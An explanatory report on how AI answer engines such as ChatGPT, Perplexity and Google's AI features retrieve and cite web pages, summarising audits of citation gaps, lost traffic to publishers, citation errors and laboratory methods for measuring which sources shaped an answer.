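# Retrieval-augmented generation as an attribution problem: why sources get little credit or traffic from AI answers

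## How AI answers use web pages, and what a link gives a source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for a particular question and writes its answer from them. ChatGPT's web search and Perplexity work this way, as do the two AI features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are written summaries on the ordinary results page, while AI Mode is a separate conversational search that gives an answer instead of a list of results. Such products are called answer engines. Their sources are the web pages they draw on and, by extension, the people and companies that publish those pages.

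Attribution means identifying which sources contributed to an answer. Search engines hardly needed it, because they produced lists of links, and a link already identifies its page. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe how crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, indexed content to send human readers to the sites that published it. Agarwal and Sen, writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, call this relationship "remarkably stable" over two decades. An answer engine's crawler fetches the same pages, but what the publisher gets in return now depends on a series of steps it cannot see.

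### From a question to an answer

In a hypothetical example, someone asks which tomatoes survive late blight, a fungus-like disease, in a wet summer. An amateur gardener has grown thirty varieties side by side for six years and posted online which ones died.

The engine may not search at all. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on themselves. Blight resistance changes slowly, so the model might well answer from what it learned in training.

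If a search runs, the model writes the queries. Google calls its version "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. A question about fixing a weedy lawn, for example, might set off parallel searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Later queries can build on earlier results. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8, and ChatGPT first searches for drug development on that target, then for conference news about one compound.

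The search queries keep little of the user's wording. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data stream that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser, across four model versions, between late March and late July 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant ran an average of 1.45 queries per answer, while GPT-5.4 Thinking ran 11.82 over about three rounds of searching. Neither ever searched for the question exactly as the user typed it. When the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in 69.6% of runs, which puts Chinese-language pages at a disadvantage before ranking begins.

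The queries go to a search index, which returns a ranked list of pages. Sites that block OpenAI's search crawler are not eligible for ChatGPT's list. For its AI features, Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet, and it says these features rely on its ordinary ranking systems. But a high rank in ordinary search may count for little in other AI products. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about American home internet service to the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs 13 times up to early October. Of the pages that ChatGPT's model retrieved, 97% were absent from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. So were 93% of the pages that Gemini cited, although Gemini searches through Google. The Gemini API is a different product from AI Overviews, so this does not refute Google's description of AI Overviews.

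Software then places passages from the retrieved pages in the model's context, the limited amount of text that the model can process before it writes. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites an evaluation by Medrano and colleagues in which running several queries found more of the relevant documents, but a second round of ranking and the limit on context length could eliminate the gain.

In the final step, the language model writes the answer. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) expresses this step as *a* = Ψ(*q*, *S*), where *q* is the question, *S* the ordered list of sources, Ψ the language model and *a* the answer. The output is text, with no record of how much each source contributed. The model usually includes citations, the visible references to particular pages, because developers instruct it to. It generates them as part of the text, so they can be wrong like any other part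 of the answer.

The pages retrieved can also change when the same question is repeated. Jiang and colleagues put each question to GPT-5.5 Instant twenty times. On average, 44.5% of the pages it retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the twenty runs, and 7.7% appeared in fourteen or more. A page used for one answer could therefore be missing the next time someone asks the same question.

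### What training leaves behind

A model is trained on an enormous amount of web text before anyone asks it a question. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it predicts words well, and leaves no index that an engineer could use to look up the page behind a given fact. But when an AI search engine retrieves pages to answer a question, its operator can record which pages it fetched, whether or not the reader sees them.

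The same page can contribute through both training and retrieval. Google tells site owners that its models use publicly accessible pages to "learn patterns" and to ground their responses. Researchers have tried to estimate how much particular training texts matter, but in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) describe one approach, repeatedly fine-tuning a model, as expensive and often infeasible. Like Patel and colleagues, they assign value only to the documents supplied when the model answers.

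In practice, a single answer mixes the two routes. Chen and Koudas looked at cases where ChatGPT's model named a brand that the question had not mentioned. In 46% of them, no cited page named the brand either. The model may have remembered the brand from training, or read about it on a page it didn't cite. Another result does suggest a role for memory. When cited pages gave equal support, a brand that the model would recommend without searching had 5.8 times the odds of appearing in the answer. Training also affects the search. The model included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases when it already associated that brand with the question, and in 11% otherwise. These figures come from a small model answering shoppers' questions, and could be quite different for subjects such as gardening or history.

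### What a followed link brings

A visit can bring a site more than advertising revenue. Agarwal and Sen also list subscriptions, audience data, brand recognition and longer-term relationships with readers. Editors can see from the site's records which page a visitor landed on and what they read next, and use that to decide what to commission. A visitor who liked the page may sign up for a newsletter, or remember the site's name and go there directly next time. Some will link to the page from their own sites. Search engines have long treated such links as evidence of quality, so the links help bring in more readers.

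Most of this disappears when an answer restates the page, and a citation rescues only part of it.

| What a visit gives | The answer cites the page, but the reader does not click | The answer restates the page without citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising income | Lost | Lost |
| Subscriptions and donations | Lost, unless the reader later seeks out the site by name | Lost |
| Direct relation with readers | Lost | Lost |
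| Data on what readers want | Whatever the engine chooses to report | Lost |
| Reputation | The name, for readers who notice it | Lost |
| Public signal of quality | The citation, visible to that reader only | Lost |

The data Google gives site owners has changed recently. In June, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) offered them a count of how often their pages appeared in AI features, broken down by page, country, device and date. Schwartz's *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026) reported that Google added clicks on 1 December, along with the topics it groups searches into. Google withholds the individual queries, citing privacy. The gardener might learn that people ask about tomato diseases, but not that they worry about wet summers. The report also doesn't cover what readers who stay on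 Google do next.

The loss of links could compound. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found that each standard deviation increase in the number of sites linking to a page was associated with 22.7% more citations. Gemini accounted for most of this association. They counted the links after the citations, so either could have caused the other. If links do lead to citations, a page that people no longer visit will collect fewer new links and gradually drop out of later answers.

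Sites that don't depend on advertising can also lose out when readers don't visit. Wikipedia carries no ads and sells no subscriptions, but it finds its volunteer editors among its readers and asks for donations on its own pages. Someone who gets the substance of an article from an AI answer doesn't see the edit button or the donation appeal. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text for free but requires credit in return.

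Forums and review sites also depend on unpaid writers. Ye and Yoganarasimhan point to Reddit's "karma" score, which reflects how helpful other users found someone's posts, and to the "Elite" badge that Yelp gives its best reviewers. Both need people to read and rate individual contributions, so they weaken when people read a summary instead. Paying the forum's owner a licence fee would not restore them. The gardener may have no commercial interest, and may have kept the trial going for six summers because other growers wrote in with questions and thanks.

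### Credit, traffic and payment

Credit means that the answer names the source, traffic means that a reader visits the source's site, and payment means that the source receives money. Each can occur without the others, though people often discuss them as if one led to the rest.

A source can get credit, traffic or payment without getting the other two. If an AI answer cites a site that has no licensing deal and nobody clicks the link, the site gets only credit. ChatGPT can also send a page traffic without crediting it, because its Sources panel lists what OpenAI calls "other relevant links" next to the cited ones. A reader may follow one of these links even though no sentence in the answer refers to the page. A site can get payment alone through a pay-per-crawl scheme such as that of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The AI company pays each time its crawler fetches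 a page and, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan note, it pays whether or not the content shapes the answer.

Agarwal and Sen argue that licence fees could replace some lost advertising income, but not subscriber recruitment, audience data or a direct relationship with readers. Bigger citations would help Wikipedia more than they would help a newspaper that depends on subscriptions, unless readers also clicked on them.

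### Where a source drops out

Suppose a thousand people ask about the tomatoes, and the engine runs no search for 200 of them. The gardener's results may have been in the training text and may even have shaped those replies, but the engine has no list of pages from which to cite them. Chen and Koudas collected ChatGPT answers, then replayed the questions to its model to see whether it searched. Among questions for which it ran no search, 83.1% of the earlier answers contained no citation, compared with 7.1% among questions for which it did.

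In the other 800 cases the engine fetches ten pages, and four of them contribute nothing to the answer. Some are irrelevant, and others repeat what a higher-ranked page already covers. Chance also plays a part, because the order in which a model sees the sources can affect which ones it cites. Chen and Koudas showed the models eight real sources in rotating order. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when the same source came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

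That experiment counts citations because use is hard to observe. Removing a page and checking whether the answer gets worse can miss pages that were used. In a simple example from Ye and Yoganarasimhan, documents A and B contain the same good material and document C contains nothing of value. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the material. Both therefore score zero, the same as C, although the answer depends entirely on what they contain.

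For each answer about tomatoes, the engine fetches ten pages, uses six and cites three. An outside auditor with access to the logs can see which pages were fetched and cited, but not which were used. The difference between the number fetched and the number cited is seven, which includes four pages the model didn't use and three that deserved credit but got none. Some researchers call this difference the attribution gap when all the pages are relevant. Real gaps can be much wider. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT's model consulted 26 pages per question and cited three.

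A source can also lose its citation to a copy. Say a gardening magazine has reprinted the results of the trial in a round-up, and both pages are among the ten. The answer needs only one of them, so it cites the magazine, which ranks higher. The cited page supports the sentence, so a check of citations against claims would find nothing wrong, but the gardener who did the work goes unmentioned. How often this happens probably differs between engines. At equal rank, ChatGPT's model in Chen and Koudas's data favoured brands' own pages and rarely cited comparison pages or Reddit threads, while 83% of Gemini's citations went to third-party sites. Still, a broadband company's page about its own prices is easier to recognise as the original than an amateur's page whose findings a magazine has reprinted.

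The last step is the click. At one click per hundred answers, the 800 answers to the tomato question produce eight visits, shared among the three pages that each answer cites. The engine used a page 4,800 times, so it sent back one reader for every 600 uses. Appearing in more answers need not raise the number of visits by much. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, the publishing consultant Wilson-Beales (2026) compared two periods on the sites he could check. Appearances in Search's AI features rose on every site, and the share of appearances that led to a click fell on most, though he warns that his sites are not a fair sample of the web.

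## Audits of answer engines: which pages are read and which are credited

LMArena is a website where people put one question to two AI models and compare the answers. In spring 2025 it ran a version for models with web search and released the logs. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses these logs to measure the attribution gap in 13,929 answers from March and April. The answers came from 11 models: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of Google's Gemini, and five of Sonar, the model family behind Perplexity. A journal version followed in 2026.

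### Counting the gap

Each answer came with a log of the pages that the model's search had returned. Strauss and colleagues subtracted the number of distinct pages cited in the answer from the number of distinct pages in the log. They removed tracking codes from web addresses so that two links to the same page counted once. They also discarded numbered citations that pointed to nothing and links to pages that did not appear in the log. They counted every page in the log as relevant, assuming that the company had already filtered out irrelevant pages.

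| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the sample | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with an empty log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

An answer with no logged pages has a gap of zero, the same score as an answer that cites every page it read. The 39% of answers overall with no gap therefore include many that drew only on what the model had learned in training. Among answers with logged pages, Gemini cited none of those pages 88% of the time, compared with 9% for Sonar and 2% for GPT-4o.

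Because so many gaps are exactly zero, the authors used a hurdle model. It estimates whether an answer has any gap at all, then how large the gap is when there is one, and multiplies the two:

E[gap] = P(gap > 0) × E[gap | gap > 0]

The first part is a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a gap from the model family, the topic and the length of the answer. The second part covers only answers that have a gap. It fits a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts with a long tail of large values. If *p* is the probability of any gap and *f* is the negative binomial with mean λ and spread α, then

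P(gap = 0) = 1 − *p*

P(gap = *y*) = *p* × *f*(*y*; λ, α) / (1 − *f*(0; λ, α)) for *y* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The division removes the zeros from *f* because the first part already accounts for them. The mean λ depends on the same three factors as the odds, and on the number of pages in the log.

To compare the families, the authors predicted the average number of uncited pages for a standard case, a question about current affairs with five pages in the log and an answer of 2,089 characters. The predicted averages are 3.12 for Sonar, 3.04 for Gemini and 0.18 for GPT-4o. Sonar is predicted to leave at least one page uncited in 99.3% of such answers, and Gemini in 70.3%. Dividing the averages by these probabilities gives the average number of uncited pages in answers that have any, which is 3.1 for Sonar and 4.3 for Gemini. In those answers, Sonar therefore cites about two of the five pages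 on average, and Gemini less than one.

The standard case understates Sonar's gap because it assumes five logged pages, and Sonar usually logged ten. Each extra logged page raised the expected number of uncited pages by 13%, and Sonar's actual median gap was five pages. Doubling an answer's length cut the expected number of uncited pages by about 11%.

In the paper's regression, the odds of having any gap were 76% higher for shopping questions than for software questions. The paper incorrectly gives this as gaps 76% larger than in other categories. The predicted gap for shopping questions was 21% larger than for software questions with Gemini (3.51 pages against 2.89) and slightly smaller with Sonar (3.66 against 3.72).

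### The case that design causes the gap

Strauss and colleagues also estimated what they call citation efficiency, the number of extra citations a model gives for each extra page it reads. Every question had gone to two models, so they could compare the pair and cancel out whatever made that question easy or hard to source. For each model they fitted

Δcitations = β₀ + β₁Δpages + β₂Δlength + topic + opponent + error,

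where Δ means the model's figure minus its opponent's. The slope β₁ is the efficiency. A slope of 0.4 means that ten more pages bring four more citations.

The slopes ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, and both extremes were versions of Sonar. Versions with a reasoning step had slopes of about 0.45, while the two Sonar Pro versions without one had slopes of about 0.20. Across all 11 models, the variance within families was almost eight times the variance between them. The authors therefore conclude that design choices drive the gap. A technical limit on Perplexity's ability to cite what it read would hardly allow one of its products to cite twice as much per page as another. Other settings had less consistent effects. GPT-4o's slope rose from 0.26 to 0.39 when it received more web text, but the same change made no difference for Sonar Pro.

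The efficiency figures are flawed, as Gemini's results show. Gemini 2.0 Flash has one of the best slopes, 0.43, although Gemini hardly ever cited anything. The regression uses only differences between two models. When Gemini cites nothing, all the variation in citations comes from its opponent, so the slope mostly describes how the opponent turns pages into citations. This flaw is less likely to explain the contrast within Sonar, because its versions presumably met a similar mix of opponents. The Sonar results therefore support a modest version of the conclusion, that Perplexity already sold a product that cited about twice as much per extra page as some of its others. The study did not test whether the extra citations were correct.

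### What the logs and the API conceal

Strauss and colleagues do not believe that GPT-4o's gap is really as small as 0.18 pages. About 7% of its citations went to pages missing from its log, and in their own brief trials ChatGPT's website showed many more visits than the API, the channel through which other companies' software calls a model. They suspect that OpenAI trimmed the log to little more than the pages the answer cited.

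Later evidence makes this more plausible. By 2026, OpenAI's API was returning a fuller list of sources. Chen and Koudas's replay, with 26 pages consulted and three cited, would have a gap of 23. The replay used a newer model and different questions, so it can't prove what GPT-4o did. But it shows how much the measure depends on what a company chooses to disclose, since a company could reduce its gap to zero just by logging less. This is partly why the authors want a standard format for retrieval logs.

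The 92% figure for Gemini has a different problem. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's API in December 2025, with search switched on. Their later comparison excluded only 121 queries because Gemini gave no sources, and Gemini returned 9.7 sources on average. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used software to type 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into the public websites of four engines, instead of using APIs, and collected the sources a user would see.

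| Pages cited per answer | Strauss and colleagues, API, spring 2025 (median) | Chen and Koudas, API, summer 2026 (mean) | Allaham and Diakopoulos, websites (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2 | 2.0 | 14.7 |
| Gemini | 0 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 0.3 | 7.9 |

The questions and models differ between columns, but hardly enough to explain why Perplexity gave 0.3 citations through one channel and eight through another. More likely, the studies counted different things. Strauss and colleagues counted references in the text of the answer, which would miss the sources that Google's API also supplies in a separate data field. If so, the 92% describes only the text that the API returned in 2025, and most people using Gemini's website would have seen something quite different.

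The models in the study are also no longer current. One of its five authors, Tim O'Reilly, founded the publisher O'Reilly Media, which has an interest in how AI companies credit sources. The authors did release their data and code, so others can check the count.

### Pages an engine reads but does not use

Strauss and colleagues call the gap between pages read and pages cited "ecosystem exploitation". That term is accurate only if the uncited pages contributed to the answer, but a log lists everything the search returned, and much of that may not have been useful for answering the question.

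Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, studied 949 cases in which a search returned two pages for a question and the engine cited only one. A language model compared the two pages and assigned a reason why the other went uncited. Human annotators who checked a sample of 100 agreed with it 84% of the time. In 65.5% of cases, the uncited page did not contain the information needed. For example, it might cover British tax deadlines when the question was about American ones. In another 23.6%, the software could not properly read the page, for example because the text loaded through a script. In the remaining 11% or so, the page held the answer in readable form but went uncited because it presented the material badly or because of something outside the page, such as a more authoritative competitor.

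If Sonar's logs were similar, a gap of five pages would include roughly one page with a usable answer for every two questions. The comparison is loose because Tian and colleagues used their own benchmark, not Perplexity's logs. Still, it suggests the raw gap overstates missing credit several times over.

One argument for crediting unused pages is that a page that repeats what another says may make the answer more reliable, even if the model takes its wording from the other one. The publisher also pays to serve the page to the crawler, and traditional search engines listed every page they judged relevant and let the reader choose. But a researcher who opens thirty articles and relies on four does not normally cite all thirty. Readers use citations to check claims, and links to pages that support nothing get in the way. Some engines already add such links. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative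 Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 40% of the pages cited by Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen never entered the body of the answer. An engine could close its attribution gap by citing more unused pages, but this would not meaningfully benefit any author.

Pages that supplied content to an answer but were not mentioned have a stronger claim to credit than pages that were only read. If an engine's logs are accurate, the number of pages it read but did not credit is the most there could be of these uncredited contributors. Finding the actual number requires laboratory tests to establish which pages shaped the answer.

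### When there is an answer to be cited in

An engine can credit a source only if it looks for sources, which for Google depends on whether an AI Overview appears. Grossman and colleagues found one for 51.5% of a sample of real search queries. The rate was 95% for complex questions from a Reddit forum, 17% for product keywords people had typed into Amazon, and 8% for topics trending on Google that month.

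Google also shows AI answers for more queries than it used to. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so any change had to come from Google, not its users. The share of queries with an AI answer rose from 42% to 67% in the United States. For Covid queries, it rose from 1% to 66% worldwide. Only 50% of Google's AI answers on Covid showed references, compared with 92% on other subjects.

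Chatbots vary more. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes an audit by Schulte and colleagues in which ChatGPT ran no search in 57.8% of attempts. Allaham and Diakopoulos used software to switch on ChatGPT's search for every question, and only 8.8% of answers across their four engines had no citations. The rate was highest for health questions, at nearly 12%. Much of the disagreement between audits comes from details such as whether search was switched on, and a citation rate means little unless the study also reports how often the engine searched.

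### Which retrieved pages win the citation

Once ChatGPT has searched, a page's rank in the results matters most to whether it is cited. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages its own search ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked six to ten, and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. A page that came back from several searches for the same question had 10.8 times the odds of being cited. Rank alone accounted for 26.8% of the model's choice among pages. Adding how well each page matched the question and every page feature the researchers measured raised this only to 32.5%.

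Publishers, then, can do little to win citations once a page is competing with others in the search results. Chen and Koudas also asked why some pages collected more citations than others on the same website over 90 days. The page's own properties explained 2.8% of the variation for ChatGPT, while how often the page was retrieved and how highly it ranked explained 32%. Pages did better when their titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people ask. An increase of one standard deviation in the match of the best paragraph went with 15.5% more citations, but a close match helps mainly by getting the page retrieved. Most of the remaining variation is unexplained, though it isn't simply luck, since citation counts from odd and even days agreed closely.

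The pages that answer engines cite change over time. Chen and Koudas found that about two-thirds of the variation between pages of a site was repeatable within a fortnight. After two more weeks, 40% was still shared for ChatGPT and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, these figures were 14% and zero, so a publisher that checks its citations learns rather little about what they will be two months later.

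Different engines also use different sources. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of pages by dividing the number on both lists by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.18 between ordinary Google results and AI Overviews, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, which are both Google products and use related models. Random variation explains some of this difference but not most of it, since repeating an identical search gave an overlap of 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. Small changes to the wording, such as writing "what's" for "what is", changed the Overviews' sources more than those of ordinary search.

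In *Scoring With the Engine*, 85% of comparisons between two engines answering the same question found no cited page in common, an even more extreme result. The paper covers only 15 questions, all about marketing software, and its author works for a company in that business, so it adds only a little to the larger study.

### Concentration, and a disagreement about small sites

Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 26,266 different pages from 7,675 websites. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59% of the sites received exactly one. Wikipedia was cited most. Government sites received a third of the citations within the top 25, and few of the 25 were news organisations.

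Some of the credit goes to AI-generated pages. The same authors ran an AI-text detector over the 19,154 pages they could download, and it classed about 16% as AI-generated. The true share could be higher, because in their own test the detector missed nearly a third of articles from sites known for machine-written text. A machine-written page may well rework someone else's reporting, and an engine that cites it credits that page instead of the person who did the original work.

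Whether AI search helps or hurts small sites is unsettled. Aral and colleagues found that AI search linked more to the 1,000 most visited websites, and less to the long tail, than ordinary search did. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse. In their data, the first source came from a top-1,000 site for 52.7% of queries in ordinary Google results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. The studies used different queries, periods and popularity rankings. They also differed in location, since Aral and colleagues covered 243 countries and territories while Grossman and colleagues simulated a phone in Newark, New Jersey. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

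A publisher's own choices can also affect whether AI answers cite it. Google lets websites opt out of having their pages used in Gemini by blocking a crawler label called Google-Extended. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 well-known publishers that Gemini never cited, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, and all of them block Google-Extended, which is consistent with Google's description. But sites that block it were also less likely to appear in AI Overviews, even after accounting for their popularity and type, although Google says the setting does not affect AI Overviews' access to a page. Some other trait these sites share could explain the association.

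### Rewriting a page to win citations

An industry now sells advice on earning citations, called generative engine optimisation (GEO). The practice goes back to an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, which Martinez describes in detail. They gave GPT-3.5 five web pages for each question, rewrote one of them, and measured what share of the answer came from it, giving more weight to earlier passages. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. Marketers often repeat this as a promise of 40% more visibility in ChatGPT, but the page in the experiment was already among the five given to the model, whereas a real page must first be retrieved.

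The benefit of rewriting a page can turn into a loss when a test includes the search step. Martinez reports that in SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries, rewriting the body of a page reduced its presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%. A rewrite can make the model that writes the answer more likely to cite a page, but also make the page harder for the search to find. Another benchmark, C-SEO Bench, tested 54 combinations of technique and subject area. Only three produced a significant improvement, and none of those involved question answering.

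Chen and Koudas's data may explain why the advice nonetheless seems to work. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Within a single website, they had 3.4% fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sites that engines already cite heavily use such blocks more often, so the difference across websites reflects the site rather than the block. Summary boxes, author details and the structured labels that websites add for search engines showed the same pattern.

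Targeted repairs look more promising than general recipes. Tian and colleagues built a system that compares an uncited page with a cited competitor, diagnoses the likely fault, makes a small edit and tests again. It raised citation rates by 15% to 40% in relative terms and changed about 5% of the text, compared with 25% for earlier methods. Some pages still went uncited, usually because a dominant competitor covered the same material. The tests also assume that competing pages stay the same. Each answer has room for a limited number of citations, and in C-SEO Bench the gains shrank as more pages adopted the same techniques. Optimisation of this kind moves credit from one publisher to another and gives the companies that run answer engines no reason to credit more of the sources they use.

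There is even less evidence that optimising pages for answer engines brings readers. In one case Martinez cites, a website optimised some of its pages and its total visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the pages it had not changed grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT itself grew. A controlled analysis estimated the added effect of optimisation at 1.8-fold, but a check on an earlier period could not rule out chance.

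### Credit that goes to the wrong place

Citation counts don't measure whether the citations support the text. In 2023, Liu and colleagues checked Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat sentence by sentence. According to Martinez's survey, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those products have since changed or closed. In a 2026 study also covered by Martinez, Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 separate claims in AI Overviews to be insufficiently supported. The first study measured sentences and citations while the second measured claims, so the two results don't give a rate of improvement, though the direction is encouraging.

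In the largest check run by news organisations, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from public broadcasters evaluate more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. According to EBU (2025), 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attribution. This was the most common serious fault, ahead of major inaccuracies at 20%. Gemini accounted for most of these sourcing problems. The EBU and BBC report found them in 72% of its answers and fewer than 25% of every other assistant's.

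Some answers attributed false claims to news organisations that had never made them. This could hurt a publisher more than getting no credit, because a reader who later learns the truth may blame the newsroom. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later one. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

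In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a narrower test in CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. All 1,600 queries had a known correct answer. Few people use a chatbot to identify a quotation, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary questions. But the test isolates the ability to recognise whose text a tool has been given, which any system of credit needs.

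The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, according to The Decoder. They seldom expressed uncertainty, and in several cases the paid versions stated wrong answers more confidently than the free ones. Some links led to pages that did not exist. Such links may have become rare, at least in ChatGPT, since all 22,315 citations in Chen and Koudas's 2026 replay went to pages that its search had returned.

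A real link can still lead to the wrong publisher. According to Altiorem's *AI search has a citation problem*, a summary of the Tow Center study, the chatbots often cited syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original. Syndicated versions are republished under license by another outlet, such as a news portal. A check like that of Liu and colleagues would count a citation to the portal's version as correct, even though any visit would go to the portal instead of the original publisher.

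This also weakens publishers' controls. A newspaper can block an AI company's crawler, but if a portal that carries its articles lets the crawler in, the reporting can still appear in answers, with a link that credits the portal. Some of the 20 publishers had licensing or revenue-sharing agreements with AI companies, but the tools sometimes failed to identify or link to their articles too.

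## Laboratory tests: whether a citation names the page that shaped the answer

Finding out whether a model took a sentence from the page it cites is much harder than opening the page and checking that it supports the sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also had a causal effect on the statement, meaning that the model relied on it when writing.

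Suppose someone asks an answer engine for the capital of Germany. The model writes "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cites a retrieved page that gives the same answer. The link works and the page supports the sentence, but the model would have written the same thing without it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. A model that took the answer from the page would produce the same sentence and link, so readers can't tell from the output alone which happened.

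A misplaced citation does little harm in the Berlin example. But suppose the model learned in training, from the amateur gardener's trial, which tomatoes survive blight. If it writes this from memory and cites a seed merchant's page that happens to agree, the merchant gets credit even though its page contributed nothing to the answer.

### Ways of measuring influence

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | If two pages say the same thing |
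|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a page and run the model again | Control over the pages the model receives | One extra run per page | Neither page seems to matter |
| Fit a simple model to many random removals | The same, plus the probabilities the model gives to words | 32 to 256 extra runs | The pages split the credit |
| Read the model's internal signals | The model's weights | As few as three passes through the model | Depends on the signal |
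| Compare the wording of page and answer | The text of both | No extra runs | Both pages score about the same |

Removing a page is the most direct test, but it can miss a source that has a duplicate, as in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's example. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this in long PDF documents such as company reports. They chose facts that a document stated in more than one place and covered some or all of those places with grey boxes. When they covered only the source listed in the benchmark, 76% to 94% of the four models' correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every copy they had found. For 41% to 56% of correct answers, testing the listed source alone would have missed that the answer depended on the fact. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 41%, so the problem isn't confined to small models. These percentages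 are rough, since each model supplied only 25 to 32 correct answers. Covering every copy also doesn't show which one the model read.

Removal tests can also give a page too much credit, because language models react to small changes in their input. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model received ten documents and cited exactly the right two. Removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations, while removing one of the cited documents had little effect. This is a single case, and some of the changes may have been trivial.

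Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many pieces at random instead of one at a time. They split the retrieved text into sentences, delete a random selection, and compute the probability that the model would still write the original statement. After repeating this many times, they fit a linear model to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

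Here *p* is the probability of the original statement, *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* stayed in and 0 if it was removed, and the weight *w*ᵢ is that sentence's influence. The fitting method, LASSO, assumes that only a few sentences matter and pushes most weights to zero. This reduces the computation needed. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on a known cause by planting an instruction that manipulated the model's answer. The method ranked that instruction as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

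Duplicate pages lower each other's measured weight, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the model gives an answer whenever page A or page B is present, and each page is present in a random half of the runs. The model always gives the answer when A is present, and still gives it half the time when A is absent, because B is present in half of those runs. A's weight is the difference, one half, and B's is the same. With three copies, each has a weight of only a quarter. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran ContextCite on their documents. A passage with copies elsewhere received about a third of the usual score, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. A system that credited only the top few passages would often miss it.

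Methods that read internal signals can need much less computation. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) report in *Cited but Unused* that one of them, MIRAGE, takes three passes through the model. But a signal that works in one model may fail in another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested attention, which reflects how strongly a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next. Attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

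Outsiders who study commercial engines usually have to compare the wording of answers and sources, because they can't control which pages the engine fetches. Patel and colleagues make a more sophisticated comparison by having a second language model score how well each source supports each key point of the answer. With either method, a page the engine never relied on can score highly just because it agrees with the answer.

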